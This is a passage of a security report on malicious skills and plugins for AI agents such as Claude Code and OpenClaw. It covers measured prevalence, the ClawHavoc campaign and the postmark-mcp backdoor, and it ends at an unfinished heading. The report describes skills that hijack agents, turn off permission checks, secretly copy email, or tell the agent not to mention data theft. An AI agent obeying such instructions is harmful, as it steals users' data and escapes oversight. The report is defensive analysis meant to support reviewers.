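# Malicious agent skills: why an authentic plugin can be harmful and why manual review at submission is a weak control

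## What an agent skill is and what installing one permits

An AI agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks as well as answer questions. The model plans the steps, and the program lets it open and change files, run commands and contact other services, often with little supervision. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI are agents for programmers, and they commonly run on the user's own computer.

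An agent skill is a package of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads to do one kind of task. Anyone can write one and offer it to strangers, so catalogues have to decide which skills to list, and companies have to decide which ones their staff may install. A skill can be authentic, meaning that the publisher it names actually released it, and still harm the person who installs it, so confirming its origin is not enough to approve it.

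A skill is a folder. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires the folder to contain a text file called SKILL.md, which starts with a short header giving the skill's name and a description of up to 1,024 characters. The rest of the file contains the instructions, written in ordinary prose with no required format. The folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

A plugin is a larger installable bundle. The components in Anthropic's *Plugins reference* include skills, hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments, such as the start of a session) and MCP servers. An MCP server is a separately run program that offers tools to an agent, for instance a database search or a calendar. The initials stand for Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections that dates from November 2024. These things differ in where their code runs:

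| Extension | What it adds | Where its code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Instructions, sometimes scripts | Wherever the agent runs its commands, which for an agent on a laptop means the laptop |
| Local MCP server | Tools | On the user's computer, as a separate process |
| Remote MCP server | Tools | On its operator's computers, which the agent reaches over the network |
| Plugin | Any mixture of these, and hooks | In several places at once, depending on the components |

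*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that MCP servers may run locally with the user's own access as well as remotely. The distinction in *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), that MCP code runs on separately administered servers and skill code runs on the user's machine, is therefore true only of remote MCP servers. The more telling comparison in *Towards Secure Agent Skills* is with ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in 2023 and shut down in April 2024. Those plugins ran entirely on the provider's servers, could perform only the operations listed in their manifest, and had to pass a review before publication, none of which the skill format requires.

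### From publisher to use

Suppose a small software company releases a skill that formats meeting notes. Its SKILL.md file tells the agent to put decisions first, list each action beside the name of the person responsible, and keep to one page. A short script inserts the result into a document template. The company keeps the folder in a public repository on GitHub, a site that hosts code. At this stage, the publisher and anyone else with write access to the repository control the skill. Anyone could review each change, but nobody has to. The skill format comes with a validation tool that checks the header and naming rules, but a harmful skill can satisfy both.

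A registry is a public site or index where people find and install skills. (Anthropic calls its catalogues of plugins marketplaces.) The registry's operator is the first outsider who can examine a skill before users find it. Some operators take submissions, as Anthropic does for its official marketplace. Others index what is already public. The two community registries that Liu and colleagues studied crawl public repositories and collect descriptions of the skills there, and neither vets what it lists. When a registry only indexes skills, the files stay in the publisher's repository, where the publisher can keep changing them. Even an operator's review may not be a security check. Anthropic reviews connectors against its listing criteria before adding them to its directory, but does not security-audit any MCP server.

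The user decides whether to install a plugin, or an administrator decides for many users. In Claude Code, adding a marketplace does not install any plugins. The user picks a plugin and opens its details pane, which Anthropic's installation guide describes. The pane shows the publisher's description and can list the commands, skills, hooks and servers the plugin will add. For a plugin from a local or custom marketplace, it may show only a notice that Claude Code will discover the components at installation. The user then chooses whether the plugin applies to all projects on the machine, to one repository, or to everyone who works in that repository. Claude Code also installs any plugins the chosen one depends on, so users can end up with plugins whose details pane they never opened.

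A careful user could read the files before installing a skill. *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (Anthropic, 2025), the post that launched the format, advises installing skills only from trusted sources and thoroughly auditing any others. Red Hat (2026), a business software company, claims that most developers install plugins without reading any of the source, but gives no figures. The claim is plausible for something as mundane as a notes formatter.

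When a session starts, the agent loads only the name and description of each installed skill, roughly 100 tokens apiece (a token is a word or part of one). If the user asks for a tidy version of this morning's notes, the model matches the request to the formatter's description, reads all of SKILL.md, then opens the template and runs the script as the instructions direct. The agent can run a bundled script without first loading its code into the model's working text, which Anthropic presents as a convenience. But this means the model may never have read the code it runs, so nobody can rely on it to notice something odd there.

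According to Anthropic's *Extend Claude with skills*, a skill's instructions also stay in the conversation for the rest of the session. If the user moves on from the notes to the payroll spreadsheet, the formatter's instructions are still part of the model's input.

Later versions of a plugin arrive through the same channel as the first, and a review of the first version does not cover them. By default, Claude Code automatically updates plugins from most of Anthropic's official marketplaces, but not those from third-party marketplaces unless the user turns automatic updates on.

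### Why a skill needs no software flaw to do harm

A malicious skill is one built or altered to act against the person who installs it. Skills run with privileges the user has already granted, and Liu and colleagues observe that this removes the exploitation stage of an attack. The publisher therefore does not need the kind of mistake that attackers generally exploit to break into a computer, such as a program that mishandles a malformed file.

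Scripts are the more familiar risk. Anthropic's *Discover and install prebuilt plugins through marketplaces* warns that plugins "can execute arbitrary code on your machine with your user privileges". The notes formatter only needs to read one transcript and write one document. But because its script runs as the user, it can also open every other file the user can open, including saved passwords and cloud access keys, and send what it finds across the network. The operating system allows this because the user is permitted to do all of those things. Hooks add to the risk because they run without the model having to choose them. Red Hat notes that a session-start hook runs at the start of every session, before the user has typed anything.

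The other half is the text. Anthropic defines prompt injection as an attacker's attempt to override or manipulate an AI assistant's instructions by inserting malicious text. Usually the attacker plants the text in a web page or an email, and the attack succeeds if the agent obeys it instead of treating it as information. Defenders can try to separate what the user asked for from what the agent happened to read, but this doesn't screen out a malicious skill, because the agent is supposed to follow a skill's text. Li and colleagues count this missing boundary between data and instructions among the format's most severe weaknesses, and one that incremental fixes cannot repair.

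A skill with no scripts can still be dangerous, because its prose can direct the agent to read private files or contact an outside server using tools the agent already has. Claude Code also supports an extension to the format that lets SKILL.md contain commands, which the program runs and replaces with their output before the model sees the text. A reviewer who skims SKILL.md as if it were documentation could therefore miss harmful instructions or commands.

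There is some disagreement about how much protection the user's approval gives. Li and colleagues describe a trust model in which approving a skill once, at installation, gives its instructions lasting authority. Red Hat makes the same criticism of chains of components. A skill can invoke a command that calls a script that contacts an MCP server, and the user has not separately approved any of these.

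According to Anthropic's security documentation, Claude Code has more safeguards than the single-approval account suggests. In Manual mode, it requires the user's approval before it edits files or runs anything outside a fixed set of read-only commands. In Auto mode, the default for interactive terminal sessions, a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it judges unsafe. But these checks apply to one action at a time, and a user who approves a command approves everything it does. Unless the user has turned on sandboxing, which confines commands to specified files and network addresses, an approved command can write anywhere the user's account can.

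The optional "allowed-tools" field in a skill's header, which Agent Skills marks as experimental, lists pre-approved tools for the skill. In Claude Code, it suppresses permission prompts for those tools until the user's next message. The field does not limit which tools a skill can use. A formatter that lists only a file-reading tool can still use any other tool, subject to the user's ordinary settings.

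What an installed skill can do also depends on the product that runs it. In an example from Li and colleagues, the same SKILL.md file runs in a sandbox when a developer uses it through Anthropic's API, but with the full privileges of the host computer under Claude Code, which has since added isolation modes. Administrators can restrict a skill's access in several ways, but they must first know how much access it needs, and the format doesn't require publishers to state this. Li and colleagues regard this gap as the distinctive weakness of skills, because neither the user nor an auditing tool can tell whether a given restriction is adequate. One can guess what access a notes formatter needs, but guessing is much harder for a skill that deploys software to a company's servers, and a broad grant of access will look reasonable.

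### How skills spread

Anthropic introduced skills in Claude Code in October 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. By Li and colleagues' count, several dozen agent products have since adopted it, including Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Gemini CLI and Codex. In January 2026, Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills from the two largest indexes, skills.rest and skillsmp.com, and confirmed that 157 were malicious. The skills came from 11,246 GitHub repositories, an average of nearly nine each, so someone who controls one repository can control several skills. At the time, no agent vendor kept an official registry of all the skills in use. Li and colleagues report that the community marketplaces have since grown to hundreds of thousands of skills and that the major ones don't require a security review.

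On 6 August 2026, a group of companies published Agent Plugins 1.0, a shared plugin format. The Agent Plugins front page and GitHub's *Agent Plugins 1.0 in VS Code, Copilot CLI, and the Copilot app* (2026) both list a steering committee from Amazon, Cursor (which GitHub lists under its maker, Anysphere), Microsoft, OpenAI and Vercel. Hou, Wang and Blount (2026), in *Agent Plugins package your skills, tools, and more*, announced the same day that Google was joining as a core maintainer. Vercel's *Introducing Agent Plugins* lists ChatGPT and Codex, Cursor, GitHub Copilot, Kiro and VS Code as supporting the format at launch. Anthropic appears on none of these lists, and Claude Code has its own plugin format, with the manifest in a different place. Apache Magpie, an open-source project, ships both kinds of manifest because in August 2026 no single kind worked in every agent.

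The Agent Plugins specification defines a plugin as a folder with a manifest called plugin.json, a place for skills, and a file that lists local or remote MCP servers. The manifest must give the plugin's name and the version of the standard it follows, and may add a description, an author, a licence and a few similar details. It has no field for the permissions a plugin needs, or for a signature or hash that would show whether someone had altered the plugin. The author's name can be any text. Client programs must refuse package files that lie outside the plugin's folder, but the specification states that this rule does not sandbox the processes a plugin starts.

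*From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026), written on behalf of the steering committee, says that the format deliberately leaves out registries, updates, permissions, approval prompts, sandboxing, publisher identity and signatures. This is a defensible way to get competing companies to agree on a standard, but it means that conformity shows only that a plugin is packaged correctly. A conforming plugin may also include folders meant for one client, containing hooks for instance, which other clients ignore. The same package can therefore run more code in one product than in another, so an approval is worth little unless it names the product.

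Anyone deciding whether to install a skill therefore has to establish trust in other ways. This report first describes what malicious skills have done and how common they are, then covers the checks in roughly the order they apply to a skill: identifying the publisher, reading the submission, scanning the files and running them in isolation, confirming that the installed copy is the one that passed, restricting what the skill can access, and reviewing it again after approval, with a way to withdraw it.

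## What malicious skills have done and how common they are

Liu and colleagues collected 98,380 skills in January 2026. By their account, no labelled set of malicious skills existed at the time. Earlier surveys had looked for suspicious features, but a skill that reads a password file and contacts a server may be a legitimate backup tool. The researchers therefore wanted cases in which they had observed the harm themselves. This makes their study a good source on what malicious skills do, but a much weaker one on how common they are.

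### How a skill came to count as malicious

The researchers began with static scanning, which checks a skill's files automatically without running them. They wrote 14 patterns for behaviour such as reading stored keys, sending data to outside addresses, or fetching and running a program. They kept a pattern if it appeared in a documented attack or matched the risk lists of OWASP, a software security non-profit. Pattern matching works poorly on free-form prose, so they also used OpenAI's GPT-5.2 to check the instructions files for text meant to override the user, escape notice or steer the agent towards unsafe actions. At least one pattern matched in 4,287 skills (4.4%), and the researchers treated the other 94,093 as likely benign.

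The researchers then ran each of the 4,287 skills in a sandbox, an isolated environment in which they had placed fake passwords and keys as bait. They started each skill several times with different inputs, for up to 60 seconds, and recorded its network traffic and the files it touched. In 762 cases they saw at least one runtime indicator: the skill sent the fake keys out, contacted an address its documentation did not mention, unpacked concealed code, or unexpectedly tried to act as an administrator.

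Two researchers independently reviewed all 762 skills. Each read the logs and the code, compared the skill's documentation with its behaviour, and gave a verdict with a confidence rating from 1 (uncertain) to 3 (definite). A skill counted as malicious only if both judged it malicious with a confidence of at least 2. They disagreed on nine skills, and gathered more evidence before settling those, such as recordings of keys leaving the sandbox. This left 157 confirmed malicious skills. "Confirmed" therefore means that two people saw harmful behaviour and judged it deliberate, based on the skill's behaviour and documentation as well as its code. They could still be wrong about intent.

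The researchers offer two further reasons to believe that the 157 skills are malicious. First, the registries have removed all of them or dropped them from their indexes. This is some support, although a maintainer who receives a malware report has little reason to keep listing the skill. Second, the method reached 99.6% precision (the share of flagged skills that are malicious) on a test set of 300 skills. But half of that set consisted of the study's own confirmed cases, which made up only about one in 627 skills in the registries, so the score doesn't show how the method would perform on ordinary submissions.

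### What the confirmed skills did

In the study, a skill is malicious if it shows at least one of six kinds of behaviour, along with signs of intent. The examples below all come from the study's 157 malicious skills.

| Behaviour | Example |
|---|---|
| Credential theft | A workflow tool collected passwords and keys and sent them to a supposed analytics service |
| Data exfiltration (sending private data out) | A near-copy of a legitimate presentation skill uploaded the user's files |
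| Remote execution | Skills posing as well-known brands' tools fetched and ran outside code |
| Privilege abuse | Three skills switched off the agent's own permission checks |
| Agent manipulation | An email skill had the agent secretly copy every message to an outsider |
| Hidden functionality | A calculator gave an outsider control of the computer |

Most of the skills combined several of these. The researchers labelled 632 problems, an average of four per skill, and 80.3% of the skills had three or more. They take this as a sign that the harm was deliberate, since carelessness rarely produces a package that collects keys, sends them out and also discourages the agent from mentioning it. About three quarters of the skills ran commands or outside code, 68.2% targeted credentials, and 57.3% sent data out. Many had innocent-sounding names, and the length of a skill's instructions file was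 unrelated to the number of problems in it.

The most important finding for a reviewer is that 532 of the 632 problems (84.2%) were in the instructions file and only 8.5% were in scripts, so someone who reads the code and skims the prose will miss most of them. The study counts 209 problems that were broadly attempts to manipulate the model, so at least 323 of those in the instructions file were more familiar attack steps, such as fetching a program and running it, written as prose for the agent to follow.

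The researchers found behaviour that nobody could have inferred from the public description in 115 of the 157 malicious skills (73.2%), most often undocumented network destinations. Liu and colleagues conclude that comparing a skill's description with its behaviour is the most productive single check, reasoning that honest developers have no reason to hide functions. The comparison is useful for choosing which skills to examine closely, but the other 42 malicious skills had no undocumented behaviour. The study also gives no comparable figure for harmless skills, and developers sometimes leave things out of documentation because they are busy.

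The skills fell into two main groups. The researchers call 110 of them data thieves. These fetched and ran outside code, usually to collect credentials and send them away. Another 16 were agent hijackers, whose instructions tried to override the user's wishes or the model's safety rules. One hijacker posed as a tool for making AI more truthful. Eight skills did both, far fewer than chance would predict, and the researchers infer from this that different attackers prefer different methods. The other 23 did neither.

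That inference is weaker than it looks, because a single actor produced 85 of the 157 skills (54.1%). Each of the 85 posed as a different brand, and all shared 26 identical lines of text. They contain 370 of the 632 problems, so most of the percentages above partly reflect one attacker's habits. At least 83 of the 85 ran outside code. Since only eight of the 157 skills were both data thieves and hijackers, this actor must account for at least 75 of the 110 data thieves. Among everyone else's skills, data thieves outnumber hijackers by at most 35 to 16, so a reviewer shouldn't conclude that manipulation of the agent is rare.

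Six skills attacked the agent product itself. One rerouted all of the agent's language model requests through an outsider's server, letting the outsider read every prompt and document the user sent. Another used hooks to watch each action the agent took and pass the results on. In cases like these, the harm may lie in configuration files, so a reviewer needs to open them along with the instructions and scripts.

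### How many malicious skills the study missed

Of the 4,287 skills that matched a pattern, 4,130 were not confirmed as malicious. To estimate recall, the share of malicious skills that a check flags, two researchers read a random sample of 413 of these (10%). They classed 4.9% as legitimate security tools and 1.9% as attacks that the method had missed outright. The remaining 93.2% contained triggers that never fired during the 60-second test.

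Taken at face value, this result implies about 3,850 dormant malicious skills, which would raise the malicious share of the collection from 0.16% to about 4%. The paper's appendix calls them "dormant malware". But the main text describes 605 skills in the same group that showed a runtime indicator, though manual review did not confirm them as malicious. The researchers write that most of those were benign tools such as credential managers. If so, a random sample of 413 should have contained about 30 benign tools or more, but they found about 20. Chance could just about explain the shortfall.

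The larger problem is that nobody saw the dormant triggers do anything. Code that waits for a condition may be malicious, but the study required observed behaviour to call a skill "confirmed", and these skills don't meet that standard. The number of malicious skills among the 4,287 could be about 235, if only the outright misses are added to the 157, or around 4,000.

Even the upper figure excludes any malicious skills among the 94,093 that matched no pattern. The researchers examined 150 of these to use as harmless examples in their test set and replaced 12 they disagreed on, so their review can't be used to estimate how many malicious skills the patterns missed. For all these reasons, 157 is a lower bound.

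The 0.16% rate also can't reliably be used to estimate how many malicious skills another registry contains. Without the one prolific actor, the rate would have been 0.07%, and a second similar actor would have raised it to 0.25%. The collection left out private repositories, companies' internal skills, and vendors' official collections. It also became outdated quickly, as a later crawl in 2026 found 12.6 times as many skills.

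### The ClawHavoc campaign

A larger campaign hit ClawHub, a public registry that Liu and colleagues did not study. Most users of OpenClaw get their skills there. OpenClaw, earlier called Clawdbot and then Moltbot, is a personal agent that people run on their own computers and often connect to their email, calendars and messaging accounts. It became popular suddenly in early 2026. According to Li and colleagues, publishing a skill on ClawHub required only an instructions file and an account more than a week old.

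Koi (2026), a security company, audited all 2,857 skills on ClawHub at the end of January. It found 341 malicious ones and traced 335 of them to what appeared to be a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. The skills looked like useful tools, but their professional documentation listed a prerequisite program that was malware. On Macs, the malware was a commercially sold program that stole saved passwords, browser data, cryptocurrency wallets and the keys programmers use to log in to servers. On Windows, it could record keystrokes.

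Among the campaign's skills, Koi counted 111 for cryptocurrency users, 57 for YouTube, 51 for finance and social media, and 34 for trading on Polymarket, a prediction market. Another 28 offered to keep the user's software up to date, and 29 had names similar to that of ClawHub's installation tool. The six malicious skills outside the campaign worked differently. Two were functioning Polymarket search tools that also gave an outsider control of the computer. Another, a weather skill, sent out the file where the agent stored its keys.

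Other companies also found malicious skills. *From Automation to Infection* (2026), a post by the malware-scanning service VirusTotal, describes one ClawHub publisher with 314 skills, all of which VirusTotal judged malicious. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, notes that Trend Micro separately confirmed skills spreading the Mac stealer. Li and colleagues cite a count by Antiy CERT, a Chinese security team, which by 5 February had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, 677 of them to one account. Koi's later total, as of 16 February, was only 824, so the two teams were presumably counting different things, perhaps current listings in one case and all uploads in the other.

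*MalSkillBench* (2026), a later test set for skill scanners, includes 703 malicious skills found on ClawHub, and 607 of them (86.3%) also relied on a fake prerequisite. An instruction to install another program from an unfamiliar source is probably the most useful warning sign a ClawHub reviewer can learn. But *MalSkillBench* points out that these samples reflect a few large campaigns. A reviewer who looked only for that warning sign would have approved the email skill that copied every message to an outsider.

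### Why published rates differ by a factor of 75

The antivirus company ESET (2026) analysed 900,000 skills from popular repositories between March and May 2026 and found more than 3,000 malicious ones. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues at the software security company Snyk confirmed 76 malicious skills among the 3,984 that ClawHub had ever hosted (*Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, 2026).

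| Who counted | Malicious skills | Share | Registry and date | What made a skill count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 157 of 98,380 | 0.16% | skills.rest and skillsmp.com, January 2026 | Two researchers saw harmful behaviour and judged it deliberate |
| ESET | Over 3,000 of about 900,000 | 0.33% | "Popular repositories", March to May 2026 | ESET's own analysis classed it as malicious |
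| Beurer-Kellner and colleagues | 76 of 3,984 | 1.9% | ClawHub, to 3 February 2026 | Scanners flagged it and the team confirmed it by hand |
| Koi | 341 of 2,857 | 11.9% | ClawHub, about 1 February 2026 | An audit found it and a researcher validated the finding |

Koi's share is about 75 times that of Liu and colleagues. Most of the gap comes from one campaign, ClawHavoc. Without its 335 skills, Koi's count drops to 6 of 2,522, or 0.24%, which is between the two lowest rates in the table. An attacker can publish hundreds of nearly identical skills within days, so a rate per skill depends heavily on whether the count was taken during such a burst.

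The choice of registry probably affects the measured share of malicious skills for a related reason. Attackers uploaded their skills directly to ClawHub. Liu and colleagues' two indexes crawl GitHub, so they also include ordinary skills from many people who never submitted anything to a registry, which lowers the percentage that is malicious.

The date of each count matters because the registries were growing so fast. In the two weeks after Koi's first audit, its count of malicious skills more than doubled, but ClawHub had grown to over 10,700 skills and the malicious share had fallen below 8%. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the number of skills ESET blocked as malicious rose from about 600 to over 3,000 during the reporting period. The malicious share may not have risen at all, because ESET was also examining far more skills. An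 earlier ESET post gives a total of just over 60,000 scanned, with "hundreds" malicious, compared with the later total of 900,000. Updates to existing skills made up 28% of the earlier total. If the later total also includes updates, it overstates the number of distinct skills.

Koi and Snyk both examined ClawHub in the same few days, but Koi's share of malicious skills was about six times Snyk's because they confirmed their findings differently. Snyk's scanners found at least one critical problem in 534 skills (13.4%), but its count of 76 malicious skills includes only those the team had time to confirm by hand. Koi reports that a researcher validated every finding. VirusTotal was finding more than 300 malicious skills from a single publisher at the same time, so the true share on ClawHub that week was probably much nearer to 12% than to 2%.

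Estimates from other audits of ClawHub vary just as widely. *ClawdPwned* assessed 2,556 skills against OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications and identified 49 (1.9%) as "likely malicious". Snyk's figure is also 1.9%, but Snyk stopped counting for lack of time, so the match lends little support to either figure. Unit 42 cites a Bitdefender estimate that about 17% of the OpenClaw skills Bitdefender analysed in the platform's first weeks carried malicious payloads.

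Definitions of a malicious skill differ mainly in borderline cases. Snyk's 76 include two skills that, by the team's own description, take "no malicious action per se" but tamper with the agent's messages and try to weaken its safety rules. ESET's malicious group includes skills that use well-known hacking tools, while Liu and colleagues exclude tools for legitimate security testing. The two are hard to tell apart from outside. Koi, Snyk and ESET each published their numbers alongside a scanner of their own, which is a reason to check what each company counted, though not to dismiss the counts.

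A reviewer who needs a working figure could assume that a few skills per thousand are malicious in ordinary times, and one in ten during an attack on the registry. The first figure is more likely too low than too high, because Liu and colleagues' rate is a lower bound.

None of these rates measures how many people installed a malicious skill. Xiong and Zhang (2026) found in *After the Party* that a tenth of ClawHub's skills received 46.93% of all downloads, so one popular malicious skill could do more damage than hundreds that few people download. In August 2026, months after ClawHub announced a scanning partnership with VirusTotal, the security company Zenity found a family of malicious skills with 1.7 million downloads, according to TechRadar's *Experts warn malicious AI skills are hitting more victims than ever*. But Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that publishers can inflate download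 counts, so the number of victims may be far smaller.

### Malicious skills and insecure ones

Much higher percentages usually include skills that are insecure rather than malicious. An earlier survey that Liu and colleagues cite flagged 26.1% of skills as potentially risky. Many such skills contain a mistake that someone else could exploit. VirusTotal also distinguishes insecure skills from malicious ones, and says many of the skills it flagged as dangerous contained code that people had generated quickly and published without much thought for security.

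Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, studied insecure skills and excluded deliberate malware. In the attack they consider, the skill's author is honest and an outside attacker uses prompt injection, for instance by planting text in a web page. The agent takes a value from the page, such as a city name, and passes it to a travel skill. If the skill handles the value carelessly, the attacker's text can run as a command on the user's computer.

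The researchers screened all 48,682 skills on ClawHub in March 2026, reviewed 3,428 flagged cases by hand, and confirmed that 315 skills had a flaw of this kind. That is 0.65% of the registry, about twice ESET's rate for malicious skills, so reviewers can expect to see both. They tested 22 of the flaws in a sandbox and could exploit 21. When they tested a sample of the flagged skills with a live agent, the planted command ran in 48.5% of them but reached the skill's own flaw in only 5.0%. The agent's own command line usually executed the command before the skill started, so repairing the skill would not have prevented it.

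A skill's capabilities don't show whether it is malicious either. In ESET's analysis, 33% of skills communicated over the internet without any checks or limits, 23% ran commands, and 18% changed files on disk. Most of these skills were safe in their current version. Xiong and Zhang compared three security scanners on 61,990 ClawHub skills and found that they disagreed on 23,702 of them, so the number of flagged skills is a poor estimate of the number of malicious ones.

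Some skills fit neither description. ESET found one that charged users each time they ran it but only displayed a notice that the feature was still under development. It stole no passwords and had no exploitable flaw. Another skill was advertised as scoring the quality of videos, and needed the user's key to a Google service to do so. It was harmless when ESET examined it, but its author could later use the same access to steal the key.

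A reviewer can send an insecure skill back to its author for repair, but a malicious one is a reason to check everything else the same account has published. In both ClawHavoc and Liu and colleagues' collection, most of the malicious skills came from publishers who had released dozens or hundreds.

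## Checking the publisher: why an authentic skill can still be harmful

A few prolific publishers produced most of the known malicious skills, so a reviewer can learn a lot by checking who published a skill before opening it. Registries offer little help with this check. Li and colleagues assume that an attacker can publish under any identity, because no marketplace ties publication to a verified one. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (Bhardwaj, 2026) reports that OpenClaw did not require publishers to sign their skills as of February 2026. A company could require signatures and similar evidence from its suppliers, and a registry could introduce them, but a typical public skill is unlikely to have any.

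### How a digital signature works

A digital signature lets anyone check whose key signed a file and whether the file has changed since. Suppose the company behind the notes formatter wants to sign version 1.0 of its skill.

1. The company generates two linked numbers, called keys. It keeps the private key secret and gives out the public key.
2. It packs the skill's folder into one file and computes a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the contents. SHA-256, a common method, always produces 256 bits, however large the folder. Changing one comma in SKILL.md gives a completely different hash, and constructing another file with the same hash is impractical.
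3. It combines the hash with the private key to produce the signature, and publishes the signature alongside the skill.
4. The user's software computes the hash of the copy it has downloaded, then uses the public key to test whether the signature fits that hash.

RSA, a widely used signature method, can be illustrated with very small numbers. In this example, the public key is the pair 33 and 3, the private key is 7, and the skill's hash is 4. To sign the skill, the company raises 4 to the power of 7, which gives 16,384, then divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. To check it, the user's software raises 16 to the power of 3, which gives 4,096, then divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the hash. If someone alters the skill so that its hash becomes 5, the check fails because the signature still gives 4.

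An attacker would need the private key to sign the altered copy. They could work it out here, because 33 is easy to factor into 3 and 11, and anyone who knows the factors can calculate the key. Real RSA keys use numbers of 600 digits or more, which are impractical to factor, and real systems add further steps to the calculation.

Checking a signature depends on having the right public key. An attacker who can replace both the skill and the key on a download page can sign the altered skill with their own key, and the check will succeed. The usual remedy is a certificate, which is a statement that a key belongs to a named publisher, signed by an organisation the user's software already trusts.

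Bhardwaj also mentions Sigstore, a service for signing open-source packages. The publisher logs in with an existing account and receives a certificate that expires within minutes, and Sigstore records the signature in a public log. This leaves no long-lived key to steal, but the signature is only as secure as the login.

### What badges and provenance records add

A verified-publisher badge is meant to help when a certificate connects a key to a name the user has never heard of. It shows that a registry has checked something about the account, such as whether its owner controls a particular web domain or belongs to a particular company. The badge's value depends on that check. An impostor can register a plausible domain and easily prove control of it. The badge also belongs to the account, not to any version of a skill, so a new release carries it as soon as it is uploaded, before anyone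 else has looked at the files.

A publisher can show clean source code on GitHub but distribute a package that contains something else, and the publisher's signature on that package will still be valid. A build provenance record closes this gap by linking the package to its source. It typically identifies the source repository, the exact revision, the service that built the package and the hash of the result, and the build service signs the record. SLSA, which Bhardwaj describes as a framework with four graduated levels, grades how much assurance a package's build provenance and integrity protections give.

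Most skills are text files and short scripts, so there is little to build. For the notes formatter, a provenance record would mainly show that the package matches the company's repository at a given revision. That is useful to a reviewer who has read the repository, but if the harmful text is in the repository, the record will only show that the package contains it too.

### Four claims about one skill

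People often say that a skill is "verified" without making clear what somebody verified. At least four different claims could be meant:

| Claim about version 1.0 of the notes formatter | What supports it | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It is authentic: the company released it | A valid signature, and a reliable link between the key and the company | Someone else may have used the company's key or account |
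| It is intact: nobody has changed it since | The same signature | It may have been harmful when the company signed it |
| Someone approved this version | The reviewer's own signature on the same hash, or an entry for that hash in a list of approved versions | The reviewer may have missed something |
| Running it does no harm | No signature can support this; inspection, testing and restrictions on access give partial evidence | The skill may behave differently with other data or another agent |

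A valid signature from the publisher is evidence that a skill is authentic and intact, but it does not show that anyone approved the skill or that it is harmless. The signature is computed from a hash of the file, so a publisher can sign a password stealer in the same way as any other file. Bhardwaj describes the same limitation in MCPShield, which stores hashes of MCP server configurations to detect unauthorised changes but does not analyse behaviour.

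An authentic skill isn't necessarily an approved one, because its publisher can sign a new version without showing it to anyone. A reviewer may also accept a harmless skill from an impostor, so approval doesn't prove who published it.

The claim that a skill does no harm is much harder to support than the other three. Li and colleagues observe that inspecting a skill can't reveal everything it will lead an agent to do across all the requests users might make. Bhardwaj's tool, SkillFortify, aims to prove the narrower claim that a skill cannot reach resources beyond those it declares. Even that proof would not rule out harm, because an email tool needs permission to send email and can send the user's messages to the wrong person without exceeding that permission.

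### Publishers who meant harm from the start

The ClawHavoc skills were authentic in that the accounts listed as their publishers had released them. If ClawHub had required signatures, the attackers could have generated keys and put a valid signature on every upload. Koi later found that the campaign had spread to about 25 new categories of skill, including PDF tools and fake security scanners.

Skills of the same kind kept appearing after ClawHub introduced automated checks. Unit 42 reports that on 17 May 2026 one account published two skills posing as assistants for users of TradingView, a site for charting financial markets. Like the ClawHavoc skills, both relied on a fake prerequisite, but they used a new server and a different password stealer. The same people may have returned, or someone else may have copied the method, which was public by then. Either way, a signature would have shown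 only that both skills came from that account.

Users who can't identify a skill's publisher tend to go by its popularity, which is a poor substitute. Li and colleagues cite reports of automated accounts that downloaded malicious skills in bulk and posted favourable reviews, and of a ClawHavoc skill that reached the top of its category before anyone detected it. They also cite Cisco's finding that the most popular community skill on a major marketplace stole credentials while doing the job it advertised. Users' satisfaction with that skill was presumably no evidence that it was safe.

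### The postmark-mcp package

A publisher with a good record can also start harming its users. The best-known example is postmark-mcp, which is an MCP server rather than a skill. It let AI agents send email through Postmark, an email service for companies, and was available on npm, a public registry of JavaScript software.

Koi, which discovered the problem, describes the developer as a software engineer in Paris who used his real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects. By Koi's count, 15 versions of the package worked properly, and developers recommended it to their colleagues. Version 1.0.16 then added a single line that blind-copied every email to an address the developer controlled. The Hacker News (2025) dates that version to 17 September 2025. OSV, a public database of software vulnerabilities, published its entry, *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), on 26 September.

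Postmark says a "malicious actor" impersonated the company, built trust over 15 versions and then added the backdoor. Postmark had no involvement with the package and had not published its own MCP server on npm. Koi agrees that this was impersonation, and says the developer copied the code from Postmark's official repository, added his line and published the result under the same name.

The two accounts don't establish whether the developer planned the attack from the beginning or decided on it later. Postmark's wording suggests he planned it from the beginning. Koi speculates that he may have had money troubles or received an offer, and concludes that nobody can know. Its timeline of the attack, however, also reads like a plan. When Koi contacted him, he did not reply, but he deleted the package. A signature couldn't have revealed his intentions, because version 1.0.16 came from the same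 account as earlier versions.

Whether postmark-mcp was authentic depends on which name a user checks. It came from the developer's account, so a signature in his name would have been valid, but it did not come from Postmark, whose name it used. A user who accepted only packages from Postmark would have avoided the theft, and Postmark advises ignoring any package missing from its official documentation. But npm had no official package to compare it with. A user who looked up the independent developer behind postmark-mcp would have found a real person with a respectable history.

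Koi estimates that the package exposed between 3,000 and 15,000 emails a day. Koi assumes that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads were in active use, that each of those 300 belonged to a separate organisation, and that each organisation sent 10 to 50 emails a day through the tool. Koi admits this is guesswork. Download counts usually include repeat and automated downloads, so the true figure could be much lower. Counting users who had installed the package earlier would raise the figure.

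The case is also a problem for systems that score publishers by their record. Bhardwaj proposes a trust score that combines provenance, behaviour, community signals and history, and proves that additional positive evidence never lowers it. This property is reasonable, but each clean version of postmark-mcp would presumably have counted as positive evidence, or at least not as negative, so the score could have been at its highest just before version 1.0.16. A good record is evidence about past versions, and a publisher who plans to release a malicious version later has a strong reason to build one.

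### TrojanPony: a genuine program beside a harmful file

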